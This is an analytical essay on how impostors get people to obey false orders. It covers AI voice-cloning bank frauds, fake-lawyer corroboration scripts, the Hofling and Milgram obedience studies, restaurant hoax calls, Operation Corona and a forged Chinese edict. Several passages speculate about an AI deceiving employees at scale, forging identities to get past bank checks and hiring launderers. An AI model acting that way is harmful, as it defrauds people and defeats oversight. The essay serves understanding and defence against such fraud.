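Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm, and Open adds that a Portuguese bank had reported suspicious transactions. Molesini then tried to stay in contact with the false lawyer to find out who he was, but failed. The fraudsters deleted the messages and documents from an email service they had set up in Molesini's name.

The Romanian newspaper Libertatea, citing the Italian business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that Molesini resigned after the bank discovered the fraud. La Verità says the bank's half-year report dates his resignation to 4 March. If both are right, the false identities went undetected for at most nine days. The bank cited personal reasons when it announced his departure, and prosecutors are not investigating him.

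Accounts differ on how much money is missing. Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the authorities had helped recover roughly €53 million and that about €36 million was still missing, according to Gulf News' *AI voice-cloning scam tricks Italian bank into €95 million overseas transfers*. That leaves about €6 million of the €95 million unexplained. Open, drawing on a Milan judge's seizure order, puts the lost money at €39.5 million. Libertatea gives the same figure and reports that banks blocked €42 million in China and €13 million in Portugal, which brings the total to nearly €95 million.

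The two figures for the missing money may differ because Reuters' sources counted only the part that the fraudsters turned into cryptocurrency. Open reports that just over €36 million of the €39.5 million went through several countries and ended up in two Bitcoin wallets. Fideuram also recorded a €38 million charge outside its ordinary business in its accounts for the first half of 2026. La Verità links this charge to the fraud, but the bank's report does not do so explicitly.

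### The New York indictment

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced their case on 5 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) names Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit as the defendants. The charges involve ordinary impersonation, despite the title. JNS's *Two Israeli men among three charged in $129 million AI impersonation scheme* explains that prosecutors used "super intelligence" to mean the technology that mimicked executives' voices and sometimes their images.

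No court has tested the indictment's allegations, and the law presumes all three men innocent. Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* reports that Sheetrit's lawyers say he had no involvement in the scheme. It also gives the fullest description of the alleged method.

Prosecutors say the group began by looking for accounting employees who could approve large transfers. Posing as the company's chief executive, the group messaged an employee about a confidential deal, often an acquisition, and asked for a signed nondisclosure agreement. The message often came through an electronic signature service such as DocuSign. The group then called the employee by telephone or video, using AI to reproduce the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The false executive referred the employee to an impostor posing as a lawyer at an international firm, who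 directed the payment.

Ynet's *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* quotes one such message to an employee: "We need to bring you into a deal we're working on." Being brought into a deal is flattering, and it puts the payment outside the usual routine before the employee has heard any details. The employee has no earlier acquisition to compare it with, so an odd request from the executive is easier to accept.

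The indictment lists six companies and the amount that each allegedly lost, which Katersky, in *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies of $129M*, gives to the dollar:

| Alleged victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
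| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These losses total about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. The indictment therefore attributes the remaining $97 million or so to thefts from other companies.

In October 2024 the group allegedly persuaded an employee of a New York investment bank to authorise a payment of about $2.85 million. The bank's back office, which processes transactions, stopped the payment before the money left. The employee had believed both the false chief executive and the false lawyer, but the payment also had to pass through people who had not been on the calls. At Fideuram, by contrast, the fraudsters had contacted the treasury in advance.

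### Two voices with one source

A fake lawyer is especially useful for backing up a fake chief executive because a lawyer at an outside firm seems to judge the deal independently. He has clients, a licence and a reputation to lose, and people expect him to refuse to help with anything improper. The fake colleagues on the Arup call appeared to work for the chief financial officer whose order they supported, so an employee might have expected them to go along with him.

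A lawyer's confirmation would be strong evidence if the lawyer were genuine. Suppose an employee thinks the chief executive on the phone is equally likely to be real or fake. She finds the lawyer's number herself and calls him, and he confirms that he is working on the deal. A real executive with a real deal would nearly always get this confirmation, while an impostor might get it through some confusion one time in fifty. The odds that the executive is real therefore rise from even to about fifty to one.

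If the caller supplied the lawyer, however, an impostor can get the confirmation as reliably as a real executive can, because he or an accomplice gives it. The odds remain one to one, and the false lawyer adds no more evidence than the extra faces did at Arup. The value of a second person's confirmation depends on how the employee reaches that person.

Prosecutors say the group usually impersonated real lawyers in the European offices of large firms. An employee who searched for the name would have found a lawyer with suitable experience, but would not have learned whether he was the person on the telephone. Calling the number on the law firm's website would have been a better test, since the real lawyer could have said that he had never heard of the deal.

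This method predates AI. The U.S. Department of Justice says a fraudster named Ghertler was convicted of wire fraud in 2001 and 2007, and that prosecutors in both cases had charged him with impersonating prominent lawyers and business leaders to obtain transfers. La Verità describes a similar fraud in 2018, when the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont lost $18.6 million in a scheme involving false emails and a supposed lawyer.

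Voice cloning lets fraudsters impersonate a professional whom the target already knows. Molesini could compare the caller's voice with his own memory of Nastasi, a check he could not have made on a stranger. Before cloning, a match would have been fairly good independent evidence of identity, since few fraudsters could have imitated a particular lawyer well enough. In the Fideuram case, the fraudsters made the match another source of false support, and Molesini did not notice that it was no longer independent.

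The same trick was even more convincing when used on the head of treasury. The false Mainolfi said that Molesini would call, and the real Molesini then did, and asked for the transfers. A correct prediction normally suggests inside knowledge, but the fraudsters knew what the chairman would do because they had just persuaded him to do it. Both orders therefore came from the same fraud, although the real chairman gave one of them.

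### Why the callers demanded secrecy

As at Arup, the demand for secrecy kept the target from asking someone who knew the truth. The callers made the demand look natural by tying it to an acquisition, which companies normally keep confidential. Employees who know about acquisitions do sign nondisclosure agreements, and disclosing a deal before it is publicly announced can enable insider trading.

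Soall allegedly kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with answers to the employee's likely objections. Ynet says it included the explanation that the company being acquired was publicly traded, so disclosing the deal could raise suspicions of insider trading. An employee who wanted to consult a colleague had to consider whether doing so might break the law. If the employee asked why colleagues knew nothing about the deal, the supposed lawyer was to reply that they had not yet signed nondisclosure agreements.

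The second answer gave the employee a reason to keep quiet and also explained why the finance department had never heard of the acquisition. Normally, the department's ignorance of such a large deal would be a reason to doubt that it existed. With this explanation, an employee who broke the rule and asked around might still come away satisfied. Only someone who ought to know about a genuine deal, such as the real chief executive, could have contradicted the story.

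At Fideuram, the fear of a leak gave a reason for the subsidiary to buy a bank on its parent's behalf and made it seem normal for the chairman to deal privately with an outside lawyer. The false Mainolfi's request for confidentiality may then have discouraged the treasury from discussing the matter with the rest of management.

A secret order also makes the impostor the target's main source of advice. The employee has questions about an unfamiliar transaction and isn't allowed to ask anyone at work, but the false lawyer is available and knows all about it.

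### Repeating a short deception

According to the indictment, the group targeted thousands of companies between about July 2024 and February 2026. The six companies on the list lost an average of about $5.3 million each. At that average, about 24 thefts would account for the whole $129 million. Even if "thousands" means only two or three thousand, that would be roughly one success for every hundred targets. The listed losses may be unusually large, in which case there were more thefts, but most attempts must still have failed or brought in little.

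The group could fail often and still profit, because a false message that an employee ignores costs the sender almost nothing, while a single success may bring in millions. The scheme evidently continued after the New York bank stopped the payment in October 2024. IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud Using Fake CEOs* places the alleged theft from the British company in March 2025, the one from the mutual fund company in April and the one from the pet food company in June.

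Each target also had its own chief executive, so the group could impersonate a different person at each company. When one executive discovered the fraud and disowned the order, the impostors lost only the use of his name, which they had probably finished with anyway. The next company had no reason to connect its own chief executive with a fraud elsewhere. A group can therefore keep getting people to obey it for twenty months, even though each false identity lasts only a short time.

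Other cases suggest that the method is common. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *CEO Fraud* (2026) reports that Milan prosecutors are investigating frauds totalling €26 million against two more Italian banks. In the larger fraud, according to La Verità, a manager authorised €23.8 million in transactions after receiving emails that seemed to come from an employee of her own bank. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* cites a Gartner survey which found that 41 per cent of chief information security officers had seen at least one deepfake attempt on an employee audio call in the past year. The survey counts incidents rather than losses, so it gives little indication of how often employees obey.

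If the New York allegations are accurate, they also support the suspicion that the FBI's figures miss much of this crime. A single group would have stolen about $21.5 million in the three thefts that IBTimes UK dates to March, April and June 2025, while the FBI counted only $30.3 million in AI-linked business email compromise losses that year.

An AI's advantage over a human is clearer in this kind of repetition than in better imitation. A human who plays the lawyer can talk to only one employee at a time, and Soall allegedly needed a script to do it. Software that could hold the same conversation might talk to hundreds of employees at once. But a hundred deceived employees in a hundred companies do not form an organisation, because they don't know about each other and each has carried out one order for a different false executive.

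### The people who received the money

Of the three defendants, prosecutors accuse only Soall of impersonating lawyers. They say Hazan and Sheetrit helped launder the proceeds. Hazan allegedly boasted of having laundered more than $400 million in three years. If that were true, he must also have handled money from other sources, since the impersonation scheme allegedly brought in only $129 million.

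The group needed people to hold accounts because a company's bank can pay only into an account. Help Net Security lists accounts in nine countries, including the United States, Spain, Singapore and China, from which the group allegedly moved the money into cryptocurrency. A bank normally asks who is opening an account and can be suspicious of a new customer who receives several million dollars and immediately sends the money elsewhere.

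In a separate case, prosecutors allege that a ring opened accounts for more than 1,000 fake businesses to receive money from fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendant Extradited To Face Charges Related To International Bank Fraud* reports actual losses of over $60 million and intended losses of over $150 million, which suggests that much of the money never reached the criminals. Calcalist's *אישום* ("Indictment") reports that Israeli prosecutors accuse three men of posing as chief executives of foreign companies and using a fictitious lawyer. One of them allegedly flew to Poland to withdraw the money they expected, but the men did not get it.

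Banks blocked some of the Fideuram money in China and Portugal while it was still in accounts, where an institution could freeze it. The rest passed through Malta, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, then through a Canadian money-transfer service, and ended up in Bitcoin wallets that investigators link to a suspect. Unlike a bank account, a Bitcoin wallet needs no named holder, so software could control one directly. The difficult part is getting money from a company's bank account to the wallet.

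An AI might get past this difficulty with a false identity. L'Unione Sarda's *Truffa a Fideuram con un falso WhatsApp e una voce modificata* reports that the suspect's name may be fictitious and is probably connected to the movement of the money. If so, a forged identity may be enough to deceive financial institutions as well as employees. But the forger still has to pass new checks each time he opens an account, and imitating a chief executive's voice does little to help with them.

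An AI could also hire a launderer for a share of the proceeds, and he would not have to know that he was working for an AI. But he might keep all the money. A crime boss can send men to punish a launderer who steals from him, but an AI without enforcers would have to rely on the launderer's hope of further business, or persuade him that it was someone he had reason to fear.

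## Telephone orders that led to physical acts

The people who paid the false Quanta or the false Fideuram lawyer only had to move money, which an employee can do from a desk. Rulers and crime bosses also get people to search, confine and injure others. Two sets of experiments from the 1960s and a long series of hoax calls to American restaurants and shops suggest that a voice on the telephone is sometimes enough to get people to do such things. A critic might have expected an impostor to find this much harder than obtaining money, because the person who carries out the order can see whom it hurts. None of these callers used AI, and most of them claimed to hold an office without imitating a particular person.

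### An overdose ordered by a stranger

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on whether nurses would follow a dangerous order from a doctor they had never met. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a researcher telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and introduced himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. He asked each nurse to check the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten, whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, and then to give 20 mg to a patient, Mr Jones. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

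The researchers had invented Astroten, and the pills were harmless. A hidden observer stopped each trial after ten minutes, or earlier if the nurse approached the patient with the medicine or began to contact another professional.

The order went against four safeguards. The nurse did not know the caller, hospital rules did not allow medication to be given on a telephone instruction, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the maximum printed on the box. A nurse could see all of this without special knowledge, yet 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, and only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward.

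The researchers interviewed each nurse within about half an hour. About half of those who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high, and the rest had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The first group was carrying out a routine without checking it, and the second was trusting a doctor's expertise, so neither was quite obeying in Owens's sense, in which a person acts because the command creates an obligation. But both groups complied because they took the caller for a doctor.

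The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. The written rule therefore offered little protection, because everyone on the ward was used to breaking it. In Barnard's terms, the nurses' zone of indifference had grown to include something their employer prohibited. An impostor who knows how an organisation works in practice can exploit such habits, even if its written rules are strict.

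Hofling's team also described the situation to 21 student nurses and 12 graduate nurses at a different hospital and asked what they would do. All the students and 10 of the graduates said they would refuse. Their answers differ greatly from what nurses did when actually called, but the comparison is weak because most of the respondents were students, none had an impatient caller on the telephone, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. Still, the answers suggest that an organisation cannot learn much about its defences by asking staff whether they would fall for such a call.

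### When the nurses knew the drug

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson tried a version closer to ordinary hospital practice and got nearly the opposite result. They telephoned 18 nurses with an order for an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, and the nurses were free to talk to their colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the drug.

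| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A "Dr Smith" whom no nurse had met | A caller using the name of a doctor the nurses knew |
| Drug | Astroten, which did not exist | Valium |
| Colleagues | The trial ended if the nurse sought advice | The nurse could consult them freely |
| Set out to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Rank and Jacobson concluded that nurses who know a drug's dangers and can interact normally will not give an overdose just because a doctor orders it. But the study changed three things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. The sample was also small, although a drop from 95 to 11 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

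The caller in 1977 used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, while Dr Smith had only a title, yet the 1977 caller did much worse. A known name is evidently not enough to make a target follow an order that she can judge for herself and discuss with others. The name may even have hurt him, because a nurse who knows a doctor has some idea of how he talks and what he prescribes, though voice cloning would now make how he talks a less reliable guide.

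Access to colleagues did not always prevent obedience in a later experiment. Simply Psychology reports that Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had 48 teams treat a simulated emergency in a child, during which a senior doctor working with the researchers gave an incorrect drug order. Half the teams followed it, and these tended to be teams whose members were poor at challenging one another. The doctor gave the order in person rather than by telephone, but the result suggests that a group helps only if somebody in it is willing to object.

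Hospitals have also changed since the 1960s. Electronic orders, pharmacists' checks and rules that make nurses read orders back can now stop an improper telephone order before it reaches a patient. Hofling's figure is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen on a ward today, but it is better evidence about any workplace where staff routinely act on calls from people they cannot identify.

### Milgram's experimenter leaves the room

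The nurses probably thought they were helping a patient, but the volunteers in the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiment could hear the pain they seemed to be causing. Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* describes how they came to a laboratory at Yale for what they believed was a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time. The machine had thirty switches, from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but he grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, screamed at 285 and fell silent soon after.

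Psychiatrists consulted by Milgram predicted that about one person in a thousand would reach the highest switch. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 did. Many accounts give the rate as 65 per cent rather than 62.5 because 26 of 40 obeyed in some closely related versions.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the results of all 23 versions that Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962. In the telephone version, the experimenter explained the task in person, then left a phone number and said he had been called away. Only 9 of 40 people went to 450 volts. One of Milgram's participants, a water inspector, rang the experimenter several times, first to report that the learner wanted to leave and later that the learner had gone quiet. The experimenter told him to continue each time, and the inspector went on to the end.

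These participants had met the experimenter and had no reason to doubt who was on the line. They obeyed less because he was no longer in the room. Milgram thought people found it painful to defy an authority to his face, and he noted that when a person had stopped, the experimenter could often get them to continue by coming back into the room. Anyone who gives orders from a distance loses this advantage, whether they are an impostor, a genuine superior or an AI. A convincing video call might restore some of it, though Milgram did not test this. The Arup employee doubted a message but acted on an order after a video call.

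In another version, the experimenter left recorded instructions, and 15 of 40 people obeyed to the end. The difference between 9 and 15 could easily be chance in groups this small. Haslam and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent because the experimenter had left the room in both.

Hofling's caller was obeyed far more often by telephone than Milgram's experimenter was, although the nurses had never met him. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but one likely reason is that the nurses saw no sign of harm. Taking medicine to a patient looked like an ordinary task, while Milgram's participants heard a man begging them to stop. If that is the reason, an impostor would do better to order an act that looks harmless, much as Rimasauskas did better to collect a real debt than to invent one.

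Splitting the act between several people can also hide the harm. In one version of Milgram's experiment, the participant only read out the questions while somebody else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. Similarly, at Fideuram the chairman asked for the transfers and the treasury made them, so neither had to take full responsibility.

### A nobody with permission to give orders

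Two less familiar versions of Milgram's experiment bear on the claim that people will not obey someone with no standing. In both, the experimenter left and an apparent fellow volunteer, who secretly worked for Milgram, proposed the shock levels. Eleven of 20 participants went to the highest shock when the experimenter had given this man the authority to choose the levels, compared with 4 of 20 when he suggested them without that authority.

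Each version had only 20 people, so the difference is suggestive at most. But it fits Weber's account of legal office, since the man had no standing of his own and did better once someone with standing had appointed him. If a real superior openly appointed an AI, the AI could benefit in the same way, and an impostor could forge the appointment.

The wider evidence on legitimacy in these experiments is less clear. Haslam and colleagues list the experimenter's legitimacy among eight factors that influenced obedience, but Social Science Space's *Research Ethics*, which seems to describe the same analysis, states that obedience was no higher under a more legitimate authority. Both report that obedience was higher when the authority gave concrete directions and stayed close to participants.

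### Criticisms of Milgram's experiments

Milgram did not plan his versions of the experiment as a systematic series, and each had only 20 or 40 participants, so many comparisons between them are unreliable. The fall from 25 to 9 in the telephone version is still large enough to take seriously.

Archival research has also found that the experiments differed from Milgram's published account. The man who played the experimenter did not always follow the procedure he and Milgram had agreed on for pressing reluctant participants. Some participants may have seen through the deception. One housewife who had gone to 450 volts wrote months later that she had not believed the shocks were real, though Milgram suspected that she was protecting her self-image.

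Other critics dispute whether "obedience" is the right word. They argue that participants may have continued because they believed in the research, and would not have followed just any order. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, which reports a more recent experiment, offers some support for this. When participants who had obeyed explained why, 31 of the 70 reasons they gave concerned helping science. If these critics are right, an impostor needs both a title and a purpose that the target shares. This is close to Barnard's condition that an order must seem consistent with the organisation's aims.

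Milgram's basic result seems to hold in other researchers' experiments and in later years. *The Obedience Experiments at 50*, an Association for Psychological Science essay defending his work, gives average full-obedience rates of 61 per cent in American studies and 66 per cent elsewhere, with no trend over time. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, found that 36 of 40 people in the standard role went as far as 150 volts, where the experiment stopped. These figures mostly come from experiments with an authority in the room, so they do not show that the telephone result would also repeat.

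### The caller who said he was a police officer

Hoaxes can go further than experiments, which have to stop before anyone is hurt. From the mid-1990s until 2004, someone telephoned fast-food restaurants and shops across the United States, usually claiming to be a police officer. He said that an employee or customer had stolen something, gave a vague description that fitted somebody present, and asked the manager to detain and search that person. According to detectives quoted by WHAS11, a Louisville broadcaster, one caller caused at least 70 such searches in as many as 30 states.

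The best-known call reached a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004, from a pay phone in Florida more than 600 miles away. The caller persuaded an assistant manager to hold an 18-year-old employee in an office and search her. When the manager had to go back to the counter, the caller told her to bring in someone she trusted to guard the employee. The man she chose assaulted the employee on the caller's instructions.

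These calls usually began with a small request and gradually escalated to acts no manager would have agreed to at the start. The shock levels on Milgram's machine similarly rose in 15-volt steps. Someone who has detained a colleague on a caller's word can stop only by accepting that she may have done it for no reason, which gets harder as the call goes on.

Police officers do not ordinarily ask restaurant managers to search suspects, so the caller was demanding something a real officer had no power to order. The managers evidently did not know this. An impostor is therefore limited by what the target believes an office can order, which can be far more than its actual powers. A finance clerk has a fair idea of what a supplier can ask for, but few people know exactly what the police can ask of a member of the public, and many would be afraid to guess wrong.

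The Mount Washington call lasted about three and a half hours. Early on, a cook refused to take part, but he left the office and did nothing further. Much later, the manager asked a maintenance man to take over as guard, and he also refused. This time she became suspicious and telephoned her superior, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line. The caller hung up after she learned that her superior had been asleep and had not spoken to any police officer.

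The caller's claim that the manager's superior was on the other line was false corroboration, and it was easy to fake because the superior never had to speak. It probably reassured the manager for hours. But it also gave her a claim she could check, and when she called her superior on a number she had herself, that one conversation ended the deception.

### The courts and the company

Police traced the caller's phone card to a shop in Florida and arrested a man whom the shop's cameras had filmed. According to ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006), he faced up to 15 years in prison on charges that included impersonating a police officer. A jury acquitted him of all charges in October 2006. Lawyers on both sides thought the lack of direct evidence, such as a recording of the caller's voice, might explain the verdict. The police said the calls stopped after his arrest, which suggests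 he made them, but prosecutors never charged him over the other calls.

The employee sued McDonald's for failing to warn its staff. She said in her suit that a hoax caller had already struck 32 other McDonald's restaurants, according to QSRweb's *Trial set to begin in McDonald's strip-search hoax* (2007). The company's lawyer replied that McDonald's had policies in place and had warned employees, as QSRweb's *Lawyer* (2007) reports. The jury awarded her $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages, according to the ABA Journal's *$6.1 M Award in McDonald's Strip Search*.

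The assistant manager also won damages, although she had entered an Alford plea, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. Overlawyered, a legal blog, reports that an appeals court largely upheld the judgment but cut her punitive damages from $1 million to $400,000. The courts held her responsible for what she had done but also treated her as a victim of the hoax. The false officer's order did not excuse her actions, though she may have expected a real officer's order to do so.

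Poor warnings let an impostor reuse one story, as does the silence of companies that lose money to false suppliers. In February 2004, callers targeted four Wendy's branches in one Massachusetts county in a single night. The 70 searches show that the method worked repeatedly over about a decade, but nobody knows how often it failed, because managers who hung up had little reason to tell the police.

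Hoaxers have got people to damage property in the same way. Members of Pranknet, a group that planned its calls in an online chat room, posed as hotel managers and fire-alarm technicians, mostly between 2009 and 2011. People who believed them did more than $60,000 of damage to hotels and restaurants.

### Knowledge, company and time

Hofling's nurses could not judge an invented drug and the restaurant managers could not judge a police procedure, but Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew what too much Valium does. A person with this kind of knowledge can reject an order without working out who gave it, so even a perfect imitation of the real doctor would not necessarily succeed.

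The evidence that other people's presence affects obedience is broader. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, 36 of Milgram's 40 participants also defied the experimenter. In a hoax call to an Idaho pizzeria in 1999, the "officer" hung up after a colleague came into the office and confronted him. Another call, to a Florida grocery store in 2003, ended when a second manager came in to fetch some keys. The searches typically took place in a back office, which kept other people away, much as the false lawyers' demands for secrecy did. The cook at Mount Washington left quietly, which shows that another person's doubts may change nothing unless he acts on them.

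Nobody in these studies varied the time available, so the evidence that time matters is weaker. Dr Smith's hurry gave the nurses a reason not to ask anyone, but in a simulation with 59 students in health professions, also described by Simply Psychology, those under a heavier mental load challenged a senior doctor more often. The manager at Mount Washington had hours and spent most of them following the caller's instructions. Time probably helps mainly by allowing other events, such as an interruption or a call to a superior.

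An order is therefore most likely to work when one isolated person can carry it out in a few minutes without seeing that it does harm. An AI could issue such an order as easily as Dr Smith did, since he contributed only a voice and a title. Longer tasks, such as guarding a building or holding a prisoner for days, need several people who take turns and talk to each other. In the restaurant the caller had to recruit his guards one at a time, and his control ended after one of them refused. An army already has such people and trains them to obey, so false orders to soldiers are more serious.

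## False orders in war and government

In October 1943, the Royal Air Force began using German speakers in Kent to pose by radio as German ground controllers and give false orders to the pilots trying to shoot down its bombers. Some of the pilots obeyed. This deception, Operation Corona, had to work again every night, and the Germans soon knew about it. Two older deceptions in government lasted longer. In China in 210 BC, according to the historian Sima Qian, two officials used a single forged edict to clear the way for their own candidate for the throne. In Russia, a man reigned for eleven months under a dead prince's name.

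### Voices on the night fighters' frequency

German controllers followed British bombers by radar and told night-fighter pilots by radio where to find them. The RAF was already drowning out these conversations with noise, including the amplified sound of its own engines. Corona replaced the noise with a fluent German speaker who gave the pilots false information and orders. The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* (1946) calls this speaker a "ghost voice". Many of the speakers were refugees, most of them Jews, who had left Germany before the war and spoke with German regional accents.

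Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* explains how the voice reached the pilots. Operators at RAF Kingsdown, a listening station in Kent, waited for a German controller to come on the air and noted his frequency. The transmitter at Rugby, in central England, had less than two minutes to tune to it. Rugby first transmitted at just enough power for another station to check the frequency, then switched to high power when the speakers at Kingsdown were ready. This made the signal strong enough to pass for a German one.

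The speakers also had to know how a controller talked. West, in *RAF Bomber Command, “Y” Service (B.26 Group)*, recalls that operators at Kingsdown, where she worked, spent years learning the call signs, code words and "little idiosyncrasies" of German patrols. The operators spoke and thought mainly in German while on duty. The men who defrauded Fideuram also knew who worked with whom before they sent a message, but the RAF had far longer to study its targets.

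According to West, the false controllers gave wrong tuning counts to keep fighters from going into action, contradicted real orders, and warned of fog so that pilots would land. Sometimes they just read poetry or relayed Hitler's speeches to interfere. The fog warning was a particularly good order to forge. A pilot risked less by obeying a false warning and missing a night's hunting than by ignoring a true one, since he might then run low on fuel and find every airfield closed. He also could not see the weather at his base from many miles away, so he had to trust what he was told.

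### An argument between two controllers

The RAF first used Corona on the night of 22 October 1943, during a raid on Kassel. The War Illustrated reports that a furious German controller told his pilots to "beware of another voice", and that the British speaker could mimic his German counterparts perfectly. In West's account, the British speaker also told the pilots to ignore the Englishman who was trying to confuse them. When the real controller lost his temper and swore, the British speaker said that the Englishman was now swearing.

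The real controller truthfully warned pilots about the impostor, but the impostor could give the same warning. A pilot who heard both could be sure that one voice was British without knowing which. In a payment fraud, that much doubt would usually make the fraud fail, because the fraudster needs the employee to act on his order. The RAF, however, gained whenever a pilot hesitated over a real order. An impostor who only wants to stop an organisation from working can therefore succeed by making people doubt their superiors' orders, even if no one believes his own.

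The British had misled German pilots by radio before Corona. Nelson Evening Mail's *Bluff That Worked* (1945) reports the recollections of Air Commodore Dalton Morris, the RAF's director of telecommunications. He said the British had picked up and retransmitted German signals, and had given false bearings to pilots who asked for their position. He had heard German aircraft over London being told they were over Peterborough, about seventy miles away.

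The Germans then switched to women controllers, expecting that the British could not imitate them. Corona's speakers were on the ground in Kent, but the Germans had shot down a British bomber carrying a German-speaking operator and radio equipment, and concluded that Corona came from aircraft like it. According to West, they correctly reasoned that the RAF would not send women to fly over Germany. But the British had women ready, including one who Morris said had spent most of her life in Hamburg. West remembers a later contest between a British and a German woman that ended with both laughing too much to keep transmitting.

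A woman's voice failed as a test because the British could pass it with a suitable speaker of their own. The Germans needed a sign that only their own controllers could give. Even so, the switch shows that an organisation can adapt when impersonation is repeated. After the first night, the controllers knew that somebody was copying them and had a reason to change their procedures before the next raid. Arup had no such reason until the fraudsters had finished. An AI that could copy a new voice in seconds would have made the German countermeasure even less useful, but the pilots would still have known not to trust an order because of the voice alone.

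Other German measures were meant to counter the RAF's jamming, not its false orders. Controllers sent messages in Morse, switched on their transmitters for only a few seconds, or played continuous music and broke off suddenly to give an order. The War Illustrated describes these attempts as failures. They also made orders harder to follow, since a pilot who would have understood a plain spoken order at once had to decode it or catch it during a break in the music.

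### What Corona achieved

The best evidence that pilots obeyed comes from a raid on Ludwigshafen on the night of 17 November 1943. According to an RAF campaign report reproduced on the website Back to Normandy, most of the German fighters landed early because of misleading instructions broadcast from England. The RAF lost one of its 83 bombers. *Bombs on Reich*, published in the Wanganui Chronicle three days later, describes many squadrons of fighters in the air and reasonably good weather for interception. The fighters lit up the city with flares only after the last bomber had left.

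Kingsdown could hear German radio traffic, so the RAF had some basis for saying why the fighters landed. The low loss alone is weaker evidence that the deception worked. In a paper in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), former bomber navigator Jack Furner puts average losses in mid-1943 at about 5 per cent. At that rate, a force of 83 would lose about four aircraft. If each bomber had an independent 5 per cent chance of being lost, the RAF would lose one or none on roughly one such night in thirteen, even without any deception. The bombers also dropped no target indicators (coloured markers showing crews where to bomb), so German pilots had less to guide them to the city.

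In another paper in the journal, the historian Alfred Price gives a reason not to trust such stories too readily. British intelligence believed it had spoiled German bombing in 1940 and 1941 by jamming a radio beam called X-Gerät. Price believed this too, until he met half a dozen of the German radio operators at a reunion and none of them remembered the jamming. He later found only four occasions in the unit's records when the jamming had been effective. The Germans had bombed less accurately for other reasons, such as bad weather and dark nights.

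Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, declined to estimate how many bombers radio countermeasures had saved, though he thought their success indisputable. Furner cites Price's estimate that the jamming effort as a whole saved 1,000 aircraft. Nobody has worked out how many of those Corona saved. It is fairly safe to say that false orders sometimes led fighters to land early, and that the RAF thought them useful enough to broadcast during every raid from 3 November 1943.

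False signals could also make the Germans ignore true ones. On 17 August 1944 the RAF used metal foil to imitate a large force approaching Kiel on German radar, and night fighters went up to meet it. The next night a real force flew over much the same area on its way to Bremen, and the Germans left it alone because they took it for another trick. An organisation that learns to doubt its information may avoid the next deception, but it can also dismiss a real warning.

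Corona's speakers could send a night fighter pilot home, but the real controller was back on the air the next night and the speakers had to start again. A false order has longer-lasting effects if nobody can reverse it and if it changes who is entitled to give orders afterwards.

### The edict that killed an heir

Sima Qian describes a false order in his *Records of the Grand Historian*, written about a century after the events. The First Emperor of China died in the summer of 210 BC while touring his empire. His eldest son, Fusu, was on the northern frontier, supervising the general Meng Tian, who had an army of 300,000 men. The emperor had sent Fusu there after Fusu objected to the punishment of scholars. The dying emperor wrote to Fusu, telling him to come to the capital for the funeral, which amounted to naming him heir.

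The letter was never sent, because Zhao Gao, the official in charge of the imperial carriages, had both the letter and the emperor's seal. Zhao Gao had taught one of the emperor's younger sons, Huhai, and had reason to fear Meng Tian's family, because the general's brother had once sentenced him to death. He won over Huhai and then the chancellor, Li Si, by persuading Li Si that Fusu would replace him with Meng Tian.

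Apart from these three, only five or six eunuchs knew that the emperor was dead. The conspirators kept his body in a closed carriage, where servants still delivered meals and officials still submitted business. A eunuch inside approved the documents. When the body began to smell in the summer heat, the conspirators loaded other carts with salted fish to mask the smell. A few people could run the court in the emperor's name for several weeks because his officials were used to dealing with him through a curtain.

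The conspirators sent Fusu an edict that accused him of disloyalty and ordered him to kill himself. It also ordered Meng Tian to die for failing to correct him. Fusu wept and prepared to obey. Meng Tian urged him to ask for confirmation first, because the emperor had trusted the two of them with a huge army and an edict brought by a single messenger might be a fraud. If the order was confirmed, Fusu could still kill himself then. The messenger kept pressing him. Fusu told Meng Tian that a son could not ask his father to confirm an order to die, and killed himself.

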